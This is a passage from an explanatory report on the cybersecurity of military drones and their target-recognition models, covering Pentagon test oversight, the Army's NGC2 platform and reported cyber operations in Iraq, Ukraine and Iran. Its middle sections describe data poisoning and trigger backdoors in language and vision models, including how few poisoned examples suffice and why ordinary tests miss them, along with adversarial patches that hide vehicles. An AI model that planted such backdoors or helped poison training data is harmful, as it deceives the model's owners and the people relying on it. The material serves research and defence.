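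A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. The missing expertise included electronic warfare, a concern given DOT&E's own finding about attacks by radio.

The office also removed 90 programmes from the list of weapons whose testing it oversees. Breaking Defense reports that the list held 173 programmes before the removals, but DOT&E gives 173 as the total on 30 September 2025, after it reviewed the list. DOT&E's account fits better with earlier totals. The list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and adding the 90 removed programmes to 173 gives 263, which is within that range.

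Some of the 90 programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight. But DOT&E did stop overseeing the operational tests of some active weapons, including a naval system that fires anti-ship missiles. The Navy still plans to complete its own operational tests of that system, but DOT&E will no longer assess how well it withstands cyberattack.

Military Times notes that GAO identified a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with unrecorded flaws, but no case in which this had happened. Still, because fewer people are looking for flaws, a drop in the number reported over the next few years would be weak evidence that weapons had become safer.

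### The Army's new battlefield network

Reviewers can find serious weaknesses without breaking in. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior US Army technology official, wrote an internal memo about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a $100 million contract. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting access that no one could detect.

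Any authorised user of the Army's early NGC2 prototype could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the platform kept no log of what they did. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli's complaint that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

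Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce such risks. Palantir's reply doesn't conflict with the memo's findings about other companies' applications, and neither Anduril nor Garciga denied that the early prototype had problems.

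Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, wanted people to raise such concerns in conversation rather than in writing. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). A conversation may get a flaw fixed sooner, but it leaves no record that a later tester could use to check the repair. GAO's auditors could tell that 19 of 20 known flaws in one weapon remained unrepaired only because someone had written down the original 20.

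By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications, including some for drone operations. Army officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application now goes through code scans and risk assessments before soldiers use it, and that scanning continues afterwards. During recent tests, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had got in. These checks are a clear improvement on the security of the platform in Chiulli's memo, though the account comes from the officials responsible for them.

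A platform like this would be a hub for any drones that depend on it. If the example fleet's owner had stored its mission plans on the September 2025 prototype, an intruder with one soldier's login could have read the plans for all 1,000 drones.

### Drones, missiles and robots

The US military keeps many of its cybersecurity test results for drones and missiles secret. DOT&E put its first cyber assessment of the MQ-4C Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, in a classified report. In May 2025 the Navy tested the cybersecurity of LRASM, an anti-ship missile that uses its own sensors to find its target after launch. It planned a second test for late 2025, in which testers would act as the enemy. The overall evaluation of the missile will also be classified.

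Researchers outside the military have published more detail about commercial machines. In 2023 a team led from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany reported 16 vulnerabilities in drones made by DJI, a Chinese company whose small quadcopters both sides have flown in the war in Ukraine. The team could trigger 14 of them through the operator's smartphone and crash a drone in flight. It told DJI before publishing so that the company could fix the vulnerabilities.

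In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a flaw in several walking robots from Unitree, another Chinese manufacturer. An infected robot could pass malicious code to others within Bluetooth range without human help. This makes the spread assumed in the earlier calculation for a mesh of drones more plausible for identical machines, although these robots are not weapons and Bluetooth has a short range.

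European testers have also shown how an intruder could corrupt data without destroying anything. In 2023 a team from the French company Thales took control of a small satellite that the European Space Agency had offered for the test, altered the images it sent back, and hid what they were doing. An army that chose drone targets from such images could send its drones to the wrong place even if nobody had tampered with the drones themselves.

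Not every red team succeeds. One failed to take over an uncrewed American helicopter whose critical software engineers had mathematically verified.

Russian and Chinese weapons may have different flaws from American ones, but they probably share some because their makers use some of the same commercial parts. An attacker would still have to find out whether the rest of a weapon's software allows those flaws to be exploited.

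### From a test to a war

When a red team breaks into a weapon, that shows the weapon could be hacked on the day of the test, but not how likely an enemy is to find that flaw, or another, in time to use it.

Suppose testers with full design documents can always break into the example fleet through its update server. An enemy without the documents might have a 50% chance of obtaining a copy of the drone's software, a 10% chance of reaching the server and a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw before the owner repairs it. If each figure assumes the previous step succeeded, the enemy's overall chance is 2.5%, well below the 8% at which the operation in the original example breaks even. But an enemy who has been inside the server since before the war can skip the hardest step, which raises its chance to 25%, even though the testers would report the same result in both cases.

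A test that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a weapon is secure, because an enemy may have much longer to search. Suppose a team needs 500 hours on average to find a particular flaw, and is equally likely to find it in any hour of work. In 41 hours, the time one of the Pentagon's teams had, it would miss the flaw about 92% of the time. An equally skilled enemy team working on the same weapon for a year (about 2,000 hours) would find it about 98% of the time.

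## Attacks on the data and trained models inside the weapon

The Pentagon's red teams mostly found familiar software problems, such as default passwords and unpatched software. A weapon that recognises targets with a trained model can also have flaws in the model's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers match the labels on the training pictures. An engineer can see what is wrong with a faulty line of code by reading it, but can't tell by reading the weights whether the model will mistake a bus for a tank.

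An attacker can tamper with a model's training so that it learns something false, or show the finished model a scene that it will misread. It is debatable how new these attacks are. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that differ in kind from existing cyber risks, although the consequences may differ. That is reasonable for an intruder who swaps one file for another, but less so for someone who misleads a drone by laying a printed sheet on a truck, which involves no contact with a computer and is closer to camouflage.

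### How a model gets into a drone

Suppose the owner of the example fleet wants its drones to recognise military trucks. Developers collect pictures from earlier flights and public collections, and people draw a box around each vehicle and label it. The developers often start with a model that somebody else has trained on everyday objects, and train it further on their own pictures. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) says that building military detection software without such outside models or data is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

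The developers then test the model on pictures they didn't use to train it, and the update server sends the finished file to all 1,000 drones. In flight, each drone's computer runs the model on the camera's images. The model marks possible objects and gives each one a label and a confidence score, and the drone attacks only if the score is above a set threshold.

An attacker can interfere at every stage. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for the US research agency DARPA (Bastian, 2025), marks eight points where this can happen, from the scene in front of the camera to the database of training pictures and the model itself. Attacks at these points require very different access. To corrupt the training data, the attacker needs a way to add false examples. To replace or alter the model, they need access to the file or to a computer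 that stores or delivers it. Altering the scene in front of the camera requires no intrusion, because the drone's own camera captures the misleading image.

### Corrupting the training data

Data poisoning means putting false or misleading examples into a model's training data. A crude version, such as labelling many tanks as cars, makes the model worse in general, so the owner will probably notice before sending it to the fleet. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until a particular mark or object, called the trigger, appears. To create a backdoor, the attacker adds examples in which the trigger always goes with a wrong answer.

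Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they measure how well the model handles ordinary pictures. If the trigger occurs in one picture out of 100,000, a test on 10,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of not including it. If the attacker picks a trigger that never occurs by accident, testing more ordinary pictures won't help.

An attacker may need very few poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger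 and otherwise wrote normally. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

These models process text, whereas a drone's model has to find and name objects in images. Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tried poisoning two detectors of military vehicles, using 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training pictures and labelled the vehicles in them as military trucks. Then they added the patch to the test pictures and counted how often the detectors wrongly reported trucks. The table gives results for the newer detector, using whichever patch size worked best at each level of poisoning.

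| Training pictures poisoned | Success of the attack | Accuracy score on normal pictures |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 94.9% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

The attack worked well only when it also did damage that the owner would probably notice. Even then, the patch may have contributed little. The poisoned models often misread unpatched pictures at the same rate, apparently because they had learned from so many wrong labels.

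Although 0.00016% and 20% are far apart as percentages, they represent similar numbers of poisoned examples. Twenty percent of 1,456 pictures is at most 291, which is close to 250, and 291 pictures would be only about 0.03% of a collection of a million. But the number of poisoned examples can't alone explain whether an attack succeeds. An earlier test of the same kind of attack poisoned 30% of a much larger public collection, or tens of thousands of pictures, and still succeeded only 48.5% of the time. It is still unknown whether a few hundred pictures could poison a large target-recognition model.

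Better triggers may help the attacker more than extra pictures. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that a simple trigger worked 87% of the time in the corner of the picture where the model had learned it, but similar triggers moved around the whole picture worked only about 4% of the time. They then photographed a mug from several angles and inserted it into the training pictures at various sizes and positions. The resulting backdoor worked across the picture without reducing accuracy on normal pictures. This matters on a battlefield because an army can't choose the angle from which an enemy drone will see its trucks. However, a mark on a truck seen from high above would cover far fewer pixels than a mug in an everyday photograph.

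An attacker could plant pictures in a public collection or recruit someone at the company that labels the pictures. The US National Academies warn that an enemy can also poison training data through camouflage and deception, even if cyber defences are strong. If the example fleet's owner retrains its model on last week's footage, the enemy can influence the model by changing what the drones film. This is harder than planting labelled examples, because the enemy doesn't choose the labels and can't know which pictures the developers will use.

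Owners can search for poisoned pictures before training. Liezenga and colleagues built a program that learns to compress and redraw normal pictures, then flags any area it redraws badly as suspicious. Given one patched and one clean picture from the military collection, it would rate the patched one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. An ordinary object such as a mug would probably be harder to spot than a coloured square. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened their backdoors, so an owner who retrains often may remove a backdoor without knowing it was there.

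### Replacing or altering the model

An intruder who reaches the update server can send the drones a different model. This gives the attacker much more control than poisoning the training data, which works only if the developers use the data and the model learns what the attacker intended. The attacker can train the replacement model on their own computers and adjust it until it works. In the example fleet, one file would put the same backdoor into all 1,000 drones.

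The disadvantage of altering a trained model is that the attacker needs access to a well-guarded computer and leaves behind a file that the owner can discover was changed by comparing it with the original. This comparison doesn't reveal poisoned training data, because the original model already contains the backdoor. An attacker could get a similar advantage by tampering with the ready-made model that the developers start from.

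Backdoors inside a model are hard to find, so passing one inspection is weak evidence that the model has none. The US research programme TrojAI began by trying to detect backdoors and later put more effort into removing them or limiting their effects. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), concludes that detection and mitigation both need further research and that owners need defences at every stage of the supply chain.

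An attacker with access to the update server could crash the drones, but one reason to alter their model instead is that the damage can look like normal error. Suppose healthy drones recognise 80% of the trucks they meet. In 50 encounters they would recognise 40 on average, but by chance they would recognise 35 or fewer about 6% of the time. If an attacker altered the model to recognise only 70%, the drones would average 35, and their owner might blame the weather. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, found that the difficulty of telling an attack from a malfunction, and of identifying the attacker, creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust in a crisis. The findings come from five scenarios, so they show how this could happen but not how often it would.

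### Altering what the sensor sees

An adversarial patch is a pattern designed by computer to make a model overlook or misread whatever carries it. To a person it just looks like a colourful sheet. The pattern exploits the way the model normally recognises things, so the attack works even if the model has no backdoor. The owner's tests will miss the problem unless they include such patterns.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns against a model that detects cars from above. When they digitally added a pattern designed to fool the model to the car roofs, its accuracy score fell from 56% to 6%. A random pattern lowered the score to 20%, so much of the damage could have been done without a specially designed pattern. The designed pattern had a clearer advantage in reducing the model's confidence that an object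 was there at all, which fell by 73%, compared with 29% for the random one.

The outdoor results, which Woo and Lee credit to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, are less consistent. The tests used three cars, filmed from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. With a printed sheet on a car's roof, the model's confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level in the building footage, and to between 21% and 75% in the drone footage.

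Lower confidence hides the car only if the score falls below the level at which the drone attacks. If the model normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and the drone attacks anything above 0.5, a fall to 30% of the normal score hides the car, because the score is then 0.27. A fall to 75% leaves a score of about 0.68, so the drone still attacks.

In computer tests, strips around the car reduced the detector's confidence most, but outdoors they did worse than the roof sheet. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors spoil the strips' effect, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car. The designers also had full knowledge of the detector, a type first published in 2018, which makes the attack easier than it would be against an unknown modern one.

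### Why laboratory attacks may fail in battle

In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found that many attacks designed to hide objects are impractical in military operations. They drove a Jeep with printed patterns on it through high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. In computer tests, such patterns had reduced detection to nearly zero in all three models they tried. Outdoors, the patterns interfered with detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer capture their details.

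This doesn't contradict the results from 40 and 60 metres, because the cameras, patterns and models were different. How much of the pattern the camera can resolve matters more than the altitude. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an army might need patterns the size of football fields to fool surveillance aircraft at long range.

Their study also calculates that, at 30 frames a second, a pattern that fools the model in 99% of video frames would still let it spot the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. That assumes errors in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the model in one will usually fool it in the next, and the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

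Simple tricks sometimes work better than sophisticated attacks. In a test of software that identifies speakers by their voices, a sophisticated attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%, while slightly reducing the quality of the recording lowered it to 32%. The weapon's owner may also be able to adapt quickly. In a simulation, metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar-image model's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the model on images with reflectors raised it to 56%. Combining sensors also helps the owner, because a printed pattern that misleads a camera doesn't affect a radar.

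These are good reasons to doubt that patterns will hide an army from surveillance aircraft, but some apply less well to attack drones. Unlike a surveillance aircraft, which can stay far away, an attack drone has to approach its target. At 100 kilometres an hour it covers the last 30 metres in about a second. That leaves little time for a pattern to work, but a second may be enough to make the drone lose the target. A cheap drone may carry only a camera, with no radar to correct the camera's errors. In RAND's scenario, people also checked each detection, which nobody does for an autonomous weapon in flight.

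The need to know the model may also be less of an obstacle. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia read the unencrypted code of a wrecked drone, and an enemy who recovers a similar wreck might copy its model. In a simple image-recognition test by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with complete knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy from 73% to 8%, while one who had to build a substitute model still reduced it to 18%.

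The study left out decoys and any attack delivered through a computer network, so its conclusions provide little evidence about poisoned models or about patterns that cause a drone to attack something harmless.

### What US defence research has reported since 2025

DARPA began planning its SABER programme to address the lack of realistic evidence about these attacks. The *SABER* page states that attackers' methods have not been demonstrated in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people have concentrated too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data and communications around it.

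SABER's red team is to combine physical tricks, attacks on models, cyber operations and electronic warfare. It will first try to slow down self-driving ground vehicles, and later to make drones fail reconnaissance or strike missions. According to Bastian's presentation, the team's score also depends on the time and money each attack takes. That should help answer RAND's objection, since a pattern that works only after months of expensive preparation will score badly. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team must consider several sensors at once.

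The research is still at an early stage. DARPA awarded the defence company BAE Systems a SABER contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). The plan allows four months for preparation and nine for ground vehicles before the drone tests begin, which would be around March 2027 if the schedule started with BAE's contract. No results from the exercises appear to be public yet.

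### When an enemy would choose these attacks

An intruder who wants to stop an imminent raid would do better to disable the drones than to alter their model. Tampering makes more sense when the intruder wants to keep the effect hidden for months or protect particular things. For example, an army could alter the model so that enemy drones spare trucks painted with a certain mark but otherwise work normally, so their owner keeps relying on them. The army would have to keep the mark secret from its enemy even though hundreds of its own soldiers would be driving the marked trucks.

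Poisoning training data suits an attacker who has years to prepare and can reach a supplier or a public dataset but not the update server. It is a poor choice for an attacker who needs a reliable result on a specific day.

A decoy such as a plywood truck uses up the drone that hits it, while a drone that overlooks a hidden truck flies on and may find another. Decoys can also fool people and several kinds of model, whereas a pattern designed to fool one model may not work on the next. An army short of time will therefore usually start with decoys and ordinary camouflage.

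Misleading patterns are most useful as an addition to camouflage, especially against a large fleet with identical models. If soldiers are going to cover their trucks with nets anyway, printing a pattern on the nets may cost little more. An army that has captured a drone can test different patterns on it first. But once the drones' owner notices a pattern, it can train the model to recognise trucks that carry that pattern. If the owner can do this and update the whole fleet within days, the enemy will have to replace its nets every few days too.

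## What has happened in recent wars

If the reasoning so far is right, we would expect armies at war to try to break into the networks behind each other's weapons. We would also expect them to look for intelligence first, target hubs more than single weapons, and hardly ever manage to turn a weapon on its owner. The public record from Iraq, Ukraine and Iran fits most of these predictions, but much of that record comes from the warring sides, and outsiders can't check their claims.

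### Healey's framework

In *Cyber Effects in Warfare*, Healey (2024) sorts cyber operations by the phase of the war and what the attacker wanted. The table gives a shortened version with Healey's examples.

| Aim | Before the war | Before battle or behind the lines | In battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit information | Russian spying in Ukraine | Russian spying to support the invasion | Possible tracking of Ukrainian howitzers |
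| Attack information and networks | Destructive attack on Ukrainian government computers | Disruption of Ukrainian telecoms | Israeli operation against Syrian air defences |
| Weaken morale or trust in institutions | False messages on Ukrainian government websites | Publicity for cyberattacks, to frighten people | Possible messages to Ukrainian soldiers |
| Weaken trust in military systems | No exact example | Attempt against Ukraine's Delta system | No exact example |
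| Defeat infrastructure or weapons | Attacks on Ukraine's power grid | Viasat satellite attack | Russian and Ukrainian hacking of drones |

Healey found examples for 13 of the 15 combinations. The other two involve attacks meant mainly to destroy an army's trust in its own equipment, although other attacks, such as the one at Natanz, have done this as a side effect.

The table's entry on hacking drones in battle is the most relevant to autonomous weapons, but the evidence for it is thin. One Ukrainian officer claimed that Ukraine often inserts malicious code into Russian drones in flight. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, said it had attacked software that Russian operators use to control their drones, but it was describing an attack on servers, which would fit better with operations behind the lines. Both claims come from one side of the war. Bateman had found no publicly known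 Russian case by 2022. An entry in the table therefore means only that someone has reported such an operation, and doesn't indicate how often such operations work.

### From Iraq to the artillery app

In 2008 and 2009, American soldiers in Iraq found video from their own Predator drones on militants' laptops. The Wall Street Journal reported that the drones sent their video unencrypted and that the militants recorded it with SkyGrabber, a $26 program for capturing satellite downloads. The interception is fairly certain because American officials confirmed it even though it embarrassed them. They said they had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone. The video could have warned militants that a drone was watching them, but nobody has published evidence of how often it helped them escape. This was eavesdropping, since the militants received an open broadcast without getting into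 a computer.

How Iran captured an American RQ-170 is much less clear. In December 2011 Iranian television showed the stealthy surveillance drone almost intact, and Iran said that its cyber specialists had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that they had jammed the drone's control link and then sent it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. In 2012 researchers at the University of Texas steered a small civilian drone with false GPS signals, so the method can work, but military receivers can use encrypted signals that are far harder to imitate. Neither government has released enough data to settle what happened, but Iran did gain an aircraft it could take apart.

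In December 2016 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian military intelligence had hidden malicious code in an Android app that Ukrainian gunners used to aim D-30 howitzers. Healey puts the number of users at 9,000. CrowdStrike argued that the code could have revealed where the guns were, and linked the code to the loss of more than 80% of Ukraine's D-30s. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose figures CrowdStrike had used, rejected that interpretation, and in 2017 the company reduced its estimate of the losses to 15–20%. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that hacking had caused such losses. The app did contain malicious code, but nobody has publicly shown that it helped Russia find any howitzers.

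### Ukraine from 2022 to 2024

About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network whose users included Ukraine's armed forces. The network's American owner, Viasat, said the intruders entered through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages the modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. They used a hub to reach many identical devices, as an attacker would with the example fleet's update server. The damage spread to Germany, where a company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

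The United States, Britain and the European Union all blamed Russia for the attack, so there is little doubt about who did it. The military effect is harder to judge. Viktor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had used satellite links mainly as a backup to landlines. Healey thinks the attack failed to cripple Ukraine's command only because the country was prepared.

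Other hackers looked for targets. In 2022 a volunteer group called Team OneFist got into cameras in Russian-occupied Crimea. The cameras were not part of any weapon, but their footage helped Ukraine target aircraft and air-defence systems. By following one helicopter, the group also discovered a previously unknown Russian airbase. This account comes from Militarnyi's *Cameras Hacked by Team OneFist in 2022 Helped Target Airplanes* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

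Russia wanted the same kind of information from Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites and cameras into one picture of the battlefield. *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, published by The Record, reports that Kyiv accused Russian hackers in 2022 of trying to steal data from Delta with malware. Ukrainian officials said they had stopped the campaign while the hackers were still preparing it, but that attacks on Delta continued. Late that year, a pro-Russian hacker posted screenshots showing troops, barracks and ammunition depots. Healey suspects that the hacker had less access than the posts implied and may have wanted to make Ukrainian commanders afraid to use Delta.

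There is better evidence for attacks on soldiers' devices. In August 2023, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of Infamous Chisel, a program that Russian military hackers had used against Ukrainian soldiers' Android devices. The program copied files, including data from military apps, and scanned the networks the devices were connected to. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had studied captured tablets to look for a way into the army's systems, and that it had blocked the attempt. The technical analysis makes it close to certain that the attack happened, but does not show what the hackers learned.

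In February 2024, HUR attacked the servers behind software that Russian troops use to adapt Chinese DJI drones for combat. According to the Kyiv Post, the attack disabled a friend-or-foe system, and Russian troops lost access to their drones. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cybersecurity researcher, describes a smaller effect in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*. He writes that the attackers apparently flooded the servers with traffic, and that users could not update their drone controllers while this lasted. If that is all that happened, controllers that were already set up probably kept working.

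### Attacks on drone makers and suppliers

In July 2025 hackers got into the servers of a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front. The group makes "1001", a replacement for the software inside DJI drones. It removes the manufacturer's limits on where and how high the drones may fly, hides them from a common type of drone detector, and lets them fly without GPS. Russian units can't download it themselves, so they take their drones to service centres, where staff install it from special laptops that receive new versions from the group's servers.

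The hackers displayed a false message on the laptops and switched off the servers. The developers checked the versions they had distributed in the previous week and reported no changes, but still told the service centres to disconnect their laptops. Most of this comes only from the developers, although they had little reason to invent an attack on themselves.

Shakirov estimates from the group's own figures that two weeks without the laptops would have delayed nearly 8,000 drones. The group claimed to have installed 1001 on 200,000 drones by March 2025 and on 250,000 by the end of May, or about 560 more a day. But some experts doubt those totals, and Russian units could have used other software in the meantime. Nobody has claimed responsibility for the attack, though Shakirov thinks HUR or another Ukrainian agency is a reasonable guess.

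The attackers had reached almost exactly the position at the top of the earlier ranking, but they apparently changed nothing on any drone. They may have lacked the time or skill to produce a working replacement for 1001, or preferred an immediate stoppage. They may also have altered something that the developers missed.

Later that month HUR and two groups of volunteer hackers said they had attacked Gaskar, a Russian drone manufacturer. A HUR source quoted in Denisova's *Ukrainian cyberattack 'paralyzes' major Russian drone supplier, source claims* said the attackers had copied 47 terabytes of technical data and then destroyed everything on the company's servers. The volunteers predicted that thousands of drones would not reach the front soon. Gaskar admitted only an "attempted attack" and said its factories were working normally, according to The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack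 on major Russian drone supplier* (2025). Journalists could not verify either account. If the hackers did obtain Gaskar's designs and source code, these may help Ukraine more than a few weeks of lost production would, because Ukrainian specialists can search them for flaws in drones that Gaskar has already delivered.

Ukraine's suppliers have faced a phishing campaign since February 2026, in which hackers trick people with messages that appear to come from somebody they trust. 24 Канал (2026) reports that the hackers sent defence and procurement organisations files that looked like documents from Besomar, a Ukrainian drone company. While the victim read what seemed to be instructions for setting up a drone, hidden programs explored the network, stole data and gave the hackers control of the computer.

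Security analysts call the attackers GhostShell, and SOC Prime's *GhostShell (MB-0009)* (2026) describes their target as Ukraine's drone operations and the wider drone industry. 24 Канал links the attackers to Russian intelligence, mainly because Russia would benefit. That inference is plausible but weaker than technical evidence. No one has publicly reported what GhostShell stole or whether it altered any drone.

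Other spies have used similar tricks. Ukraine's government cybersecurity team found an earlier group that posed as drone makers and state agencies to infect armed forces computers, according to The Record's *Hackers are pretending to be drone companies and state agencies*. DomainTools' *Phishing Campaign Targets Defense and Aerospace Firms Linked to Ukraine Conflict* (2025) describes fake email login pages that imitated those of arms companies. Neither investigation named a government as the attacker. A separate spying campaign in February 2026 is likely linked to Russia because it resembled earlier attacks on Ukraine's defence forces, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-linked threat actor targets Ukraine with novel DRILLAPP backdoor* (2026).

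### The false update at Quantum Systems

In October 2026, hackers made the closest known attempt to reach military drones through an update server. They broke into the network of Quantum Systems, a German company that makes the Vector reconnaissance drone for Ukraine and the German military. They disguised a malicious program as an update to QBase, the software customers use to plan the drones' flights, and put it on an internal server. The server then sent it to computers belonging to the German military and other customers.

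Inspectors noticed the malware because nobody had scheduled an update, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona*. TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* reports that the malware could have let the intruders send instructions to infected computers, but it never reached the drones. On 12 November, Quantum Systems, a German company that supplies drones to Ukraine, confirmed that "hostile actors" had attacked it and said its drones had remained safe to use. The company did not say who the attackers were or whether Russia was involved, according to Kyiv Independent's *Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms* (2026). ETV Bharat's *German Drone Maker Supplying Ukraine Reports Cyberattack* (2026) reports that suspicion fell on Russia, which consistently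 denies such attacks.

Der Spiegel and the Financial Times reported that the Bundeswehr nevertheless grounded all its Quantum Systems drones for a time. Germany's defence ministry would not comment, according to РБК-Украина's *Хакеры проникли в сети Quantum Systems* (2026). If the reports are right, the hackers put a whole fleet out of action for a short time without infecting any drones. Germany, like Iran at Natanz, was not at war and had time to wait.

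Quantum Systems had a very different problem four years earlier, in late 2022, when its drones in Ukraine began crashing on the way back from missions and the defence ministry in Kyiv demanded a solution. Wirtualna Polska's *Ukraińskie drony nagle zaczęły spadać na ziemię. Niemcy rozwiązali zagadkę* recounts that engineers eventually found the cause: Russian jamming was cutting off the satellite signals the drones used to navigate. The company added software that could help fly the drone and a way to land it by hand with an Xbox controller. People on the ground could easily have mistaken those crashes for sabotage. It is just as easy to mistake a hack for jamming, so some reported jamming may have been successful hacking.

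### Operators, targeting software and captured drones

From mid-2025 until February 2026, Ukrainian forces and two volunteer groups, InformNapalm and Fenix, reportedly spied on Russian drone crews around the clock. They had broken into the accounts of several dozen soldiers and into monitoring systems used to plan missions. According to Forsal's *Rosja odsłoniła się z nową strategią. Atak na Polskę jako test NATO* (2026), they read the soldiers' chats, collected flight routes and targets, and learned that Russia was using mobile-phone masts in Belarus to stay in contact with drones over Ukraine.

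President Volodymyr Zelensky imposed sanctions on the Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, partly because of those relays. The sanctions suggest that Ukraine's government took the findings seriously, but they don't independently confirm them. If the account is accurate, the hackers had reached the kind of planning data that would matter most for an autonomous fleet, and used it to watch rather than sabotage.

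In June 2026 hackers also obtained data from Glaz/Groza, software that Russian troops use for targeting and command, according to DSnews's *Хакери зламали російський застосунок для наведення цілей та управління військами* (2026). An army that obtains its enemy's target list can see which of its own positions the enemy has found and move them.

The Hornet is a Ukrainian drone that can follow a marked target after losing contact. In December 2026 Dmitry Kuzyakin, head of design at a Russian drone centre, said the centre's engineers had used neural networks to break into the Hornet's software, then extracted it and run it in a simulator. According to Vesti's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026), they made it fly missions, find targets and attack them until they understood how it worked. Russian state media are the only source for this claim, but the method is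 realistic, since investigators had already read the code of the Molniya drone at Zaporizhzhia. An army that can run the enemy's drone in a simulator can test camouflage and exploits on it thousands of times without risking anything.

Claims about taking over drones in flight are harder to believe. A Russian hacker known as PalachPro said that Russian specialists land small Ukrainian drones "en masse" and intercept their video. But PalachPro also admitted that reprogramming a long-range attack drone in flight remains extremely difficult, according to Rambler's *Российские хакеры научились взламывать дроны ВСУ*. The admission is more credible than the boast because a hacker promoting Russia's abilities had no reason to invent it.

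### Starlink as a hub

Some of the clearest effects on drones came from a company's decisions about its own network. By late 2025 Russian units were fitting drones with SpaceX's Starlink terminals, which they had bought through other countries. The terminals let pilots steer by live video and were hard to jam. After a Russian drone hit a passenger train on 27 January 2026 and killed six people, Ukraine and SpaceX cut off terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. They then blocked every terminal in Ukraine that was not on an approved list.

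Russian military bloggers described chaos, and some units went back to radios and field telephones. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that Ukraine soon retook more than 200 square kilometres, or 49 by a more cautious estimate. NATO officials credited the block, but Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, so it's hard to say how much the block contributed. The drop in Russian attacks is weak evidence too. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day during the following week, but the average for January and February was about 180, so the 1 February count was unusually high. A Russian deputy defence minister said the block had not affected drone units at all, a claim that even pro-war bloggers dismissed.

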